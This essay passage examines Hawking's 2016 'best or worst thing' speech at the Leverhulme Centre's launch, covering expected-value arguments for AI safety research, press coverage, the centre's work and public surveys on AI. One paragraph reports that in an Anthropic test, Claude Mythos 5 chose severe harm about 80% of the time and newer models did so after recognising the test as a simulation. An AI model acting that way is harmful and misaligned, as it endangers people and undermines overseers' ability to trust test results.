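An example with invented numbers shows why extreme stakes favour research. Suppose the world as it is scores 0, the best outcome scores 1,000 and the worst scores −1,000, and each extreme has a 50% chance. The expected score, which is the sum of each outcome's score times its probability, is 0. If research raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 51%, the expected score becomes 510 − 490, or 20.

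Suppose doing the research means giving up 1 point. The expected gain is then much larger than the loss, and the research would still break even if it shifted the odds by only a twentieth of a percentage point. With stakes of 10 and −10, it would have to shift the odds by five percentage points to break even.

The calculation needs only a wide range of outcomes, not Hawking's "either/or". If a middling outcome with a score of 0 is added, and research moves one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the middling one, the gain is 10 points, still ten times the cost.

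The calculation depends on the assumption that research improves the odds. If it improves them by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain is 0.2 and the research is not worth its cost. If it mainly helps companies build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it, the gain could be negative. Hawking did not argue for this assumption in the launch speech.

Tegmark had applied the same reasoning to spending in 2013. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within our lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. He estimated that humanity was devoting less than a millionth of its resources to protecting itself from dangers of every kind. Tegmark did not derive the 1% of GDP from the 1% chance. The right amount also depends on how likely a singularity is to go badly, how much would be lost,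 and how much of the danger the money would remove.

Jones includes all of these. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. For a rough estimate of what to spend, he multiplies three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending: if everyone spends 1% more, the risk falls by 0.01% of its size;
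- the risk of extinction, which he takes to be 1%;
- the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times what a person consumes in a year.

The share of GDP worth spending each year is therefore roughly 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones's full model, with his central assumptions, gives 15.8%. He counts only people alive now, and the figure would be higher if he included future generations. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

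Jones's 1% is the chance of extinction, whereas Tegmark's was the chance of a singularity, which might turn out well. If half of singularities ended in extinction, Tegmark's figure would mean a 0.5% risk of extinction, and the optimal spending in Jones's model would be 8.3% of GDP. If only one in ten did, the risk would be 0.1%, and the optimal spending would be zero. Tegmark's proposal is therefore far too modest or too generous, depending on how likely a singularity is to end in extinction, a probability he did not give.

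Jones also ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. But Jones had to assume how effective the spending would be, and he tried values from useless to almost completely effective. The model therefore shows how much research would be worth if it worked, and that part of Hawking's conclusion was already fairly safe.

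There is some direct evidence that research can change how AI systems behave. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so the company is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

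## What the speech changed at the centre and in public debate

Most people probably learned of the launch speech from the news, and the coverage varied considerably even though the speech was only 400 words long. In the Guardian, Alex Hern reported the best-or-worst sentence as a balanced claim. Rory Cellan-Jones of the BBC quoted the sentence in full and turned it into a question for his headline, "will AI kill or save humankind?" He joked that CFI had the easy job of finding out whether AI was going to kill us, but he expected its researchers to work on more practical questions, such as whether a driverless car should protect its passengers or pedestrians.

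The BBC also posted a video clip of the speech on a page titled *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*. The title mentions only the danger, but the same quotation appears below it.

The NZ Herald's opening sentence gave a dark paraphrase of Hawking, saying he had warned that AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history", though the full quotation followed. Rediff's *Artificial intelligence may be humanity's greatest disaster* (2016) began with half the quotation, reporting a warning that AI "may turn out to be" the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. This version is gloomier than Hawking's because it omits the best outcome, but it is also less certain, since he had said that AI *will* be one or the other.

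Silicon UK, which thought Hawking had mellowed, quoted his passage on the benefits of AI almost in full. It ended the quotation at "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation", just before he said that it could also be the last. The article mentioned none of his four dangers, so it made him sound milder than he was.

Hawking was unsure only whether AI would be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, and he ruled out anything in between. VICE News' *Even Stephen Hawking is unsure about what AI means for us* nevertheless presented his sentence as an admission of ignorance, and TechRadar wrote that he "sat on the proverbial fence".

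The NZ Herald, TechRadar and the International Business Times also dropped "yet" from Hawking's sentence "We do not yet know which". The university's press release, the BBC and VICE News kept the word, while Silicon UK left out the whole sentence. "Yet" matters because it implies that people may find out, which is a reason to set up a research centre. Hawking's next words were "That is why", followed by his call for research.

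Press reports differed from the transcript in two smaller ways. The BBC and VICE News both reported that Hawking hoped AI would help with climate change, but he spoke more generally of undoing damage industrialisation had done to nature. Cellan-Jones's summary of the dangers omitted "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

Price complained to the Guardian about the "terminator" image, the killer film robot that had become a stock illustration for stories about AI. The writer Chace (2016) made a similar complaint on his blog that week. He thought the warnings of 2014 had done much to alert people to the progress of AI, but that newspapers had then filled up with Terminators during "the Great Robot Freak-Out of 2015", as he called it. After Hawking repeated his remarks, Chace went on Sky News to offer some balance.

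Chace worried that scaring the public could make AI less safe. He argued that sensible researchers cringe at talk of killer robots and may then understate the real risks or stop discussing them, as he said senior people at Google had. He offered no other evidence. A similar reaction did appear in the BBC article, which Cellan-Jones ended by calling robot carers a more urgent issue than "some future Terminator", although Hawking had not mentioned robots.

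### The centre's motto

The speech gave CFI publicity and, in effect, a motto. It cannot have led to the centre's grant or first research programme, because both were in place before Hawking spoke.

In September 2025, nearly nine years after the speech, Hawking's best-or-worst sentence was still the first quotation on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's home page, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, ahead of quotations from Boden, Price and Ghahramani. The page used the press release's wording rather than the speech's. By about March 2026 the centre had redesigned the page and dropped the other three quotations but kept Hawking's, including the word "yet".

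Elsewhere on the site, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* misquotes Hawking's launch speech. It reports him as saying that AI is "likely to be either the best or worst thing", so there is "huge value in getting it right", but he wrote those words in a Reddit answer in 2015. The University of Cambridge's appeal to donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, makes the same mistake. The error is small because the words are Hawking's, but it makes him sound more cautious in 2016 than he was. The Reddit wording also suits a fundraising page better than the speech's "We do not yet know which".

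CFI and CSER are now both part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director at the launch, is now its academic director and helps to run the institute. According to the institute, his successor as executive director is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. Imperial College London and Berkeley are still partners in CFI, but Oxford is no longer listed as one.

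The centre's main programmes cover the future of AI and responsibility for it, trust and society, kinds of intelligence, narrative and justice, and the philosophy and ethics of AI. They match Hawking's four dangers unevenly:

- **Autonomous weapons:** automated warfare is still one of the centre's subjects.
- **Oppression by the few:** this has the most work related to it, including research on democracy, geopolitics and injustice that AI makes worse.
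- **Economic disruption:** the centre's summary of its research still does not mention jobs.
- **An AI with a conflicting will:** the original project on value alignment has finished. The only event on the home page in early 2026 was a June workshop on law-following AI, the idea of building AI systems that obey the law.

Much of the centre's other work, such as that on consciousness and feminist AI, has no counterpart in the speech. Its largest recent public event, held with King's College, Cambridge, in October 2025, also had little to do with Hawking. It marked 75 years since Alan Turing proposed his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025) lists a panel on conscious machines, a talk with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about the prospects of artificial general intelligence, and a workshop on the future of work, which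 did a little to fill the gap on jobs. The centre does not appear to have announced any event for its tenth anniversary in October 2026.

The centre has had some influence on government, though this work did not depend on Hawking's sentence. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits the centre's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body. It quotes a civil servant, Cora Govett, as saying that Cave "heavily shaped" that body's early programme. The centre's researchers also led one of the four tracks at a United Nations summit on AI. The university has an interest in describing its own successes, but Govett's testimony is specific.

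### Research on extreme hopes and fears

Researchers at CFI later studied the kind of statement that their home page led with. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the ideas in them into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for a life free of work, for example, and fear becoming redundant. Control links each hope to its fear. People hope to command an army of intelligent machines, but fear that the machines will turn on their makers.

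In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explained why intelligent machines "provoke us to imaginative extremes". An imagined machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, but those qualities would also let it choose not to. This describes Hawking's AI with a "will of its own" well, but not his Reddit example of the dam and the anthill, which needs no such will. Explaining why people imagine extremes also doesn't show whether those extremes will happen.

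Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to survey the British public about the eight ideas. *Scary Robots* reports the answers of 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the country. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or were unsure whether they had, answered no further questions about it. The others rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. The ideas appeared in random order, with nothing to mark them as hopes or fears. Respondents also rated how likely each idea was on a similar scale.

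| What AI might do | Meant as | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | hope | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | fear | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Let us live forever through better medicine | hope | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | fear | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
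| Become the perfect friend | hope | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | fear | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | hope | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | fear | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Concern outweighed excitement for six of the eight ideas in the survey, including two of the hopes (the perfect friend and the smarter weapons). The survey did not include Hawking's sentence, but its results suggest that people will pay more attention to the worst even when a statement gives the best equal weight. The NZ Herald and Rediff had also leaned towards the worst.

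The findings also make it harder to treat the best and the worst as alternatives, as Hawking did, because one outcome could be both. Cave and colleagues think many respondents saw a single development behind each pair and reacted to that, however the question was worded. If AI takes over office work, for example, the change could mean leisure for someone with savings and ruin for someone without.

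Many people also kept away from the extremes. Depending on the idea, between 41% and 59% were neither strongly excited nor strongly concerned.

Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only two named *The Terminator*, perhaps fewer than Price and Chace would have expected. Another 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things like learning or making decisions. A film can shape people's ideas without their naming it, and Cave and colleagues thought there were too few mentions of films to draw conclusions. Still, 36 people answered with little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

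About 62% of survey respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Hawking's sentence is unlikely to make people feel they have more influence, because he told listeners what AI will be but gave them nothing to do about it. Cave and colleagues suggest testing stories in which the audience has an active part.

The survey's researchers admit that they worded the item on replacing people too broadly, so it overlapped with the item on preferring AI company. The survey covered only Britain, and it cannot show whether Hawking changed anyone's mind because there is no matching survey from before October 2016.

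Britons were still worried about AI in 2026, according to a King's College London survey covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. One in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Bobby Duffy, director of the college's Policy Institute, stressed the concern about jobs, especially for young people starting out. Few of the 2016 reports had emphasised Hawking's warning about economic disruption.

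### Later uses in politics and journalism

The House of Commons committee report on robotics and AI came out before the launch speech, so any effect the speech had on Parliament must have come later. The best-or-worst sentence has not turned up in Hansard, the official record of debates, or in committee reports. It may have been mentioned in passing somewhere, but it did not become a regular part of the political argument about AI.

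The House of Lords committee on AI took nearly the opposite view in 2018. It found many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and expected the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane". CFI's researchers had contributed to the report, according to the University of Cambridge. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected the next day that the Lords might be missing an existential risk. It cited Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as people who had feared superintelligent machines.

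By 2023 politicians had newer warnings to quote. A week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described great benefits and grave dangers much as Hawking had. But on the danger of extinction, he quoted that year's statement by hundreds of AI experts. In the Westminster Brief transcript of a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, the first nine speakers cite the same statement, Hinton and the heads of AI companies, but none mentions Hawking.

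Lord Alton, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted Hawking at a hearing in December 2025, but the words, about an AI that would "take off on its own", came from the 2014 BBC interview. At the same hearing, recorded in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick spoke of companies trying to build a machine "that will either save or doom us all". The idea of two extreme outcomes was still in use, but Mollick did not credit it to Hawking.

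The interview is probably easier to use in an argument for regulation because it describes how people might lose control of AI, whereas the best-or-worst sentence is half hopeful and doesn't explain the danger. Since 2023, politicians have also been able to quote warnings from people who build the technology, who have a different kind of authority from a physicist.

Journalists kept quoting the sentence for longer, although it is hard to tell which speech they had in mind. Computerworld reported that Hawking's 2017 Beijing address was shown again in Sydney later that year, so even conference audiences could have heard the line without knowing about the Cambridge speech. When Hawking died in March 2018, Ingham used the line as the headline for an article about Hawking's Lisbon speech. In a VentureBeat column that week, Frank feared that people would remember only which side Hawking was on.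 To show that Hawking's views were more nuanced, Frank quoted his 2015 Reddit answers and recommended the Lisbon video.

Hawking's 2014 warning about AI is better remembered than his 2016 speech. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the entertainment site Bored Panda ran a story headlined *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*.
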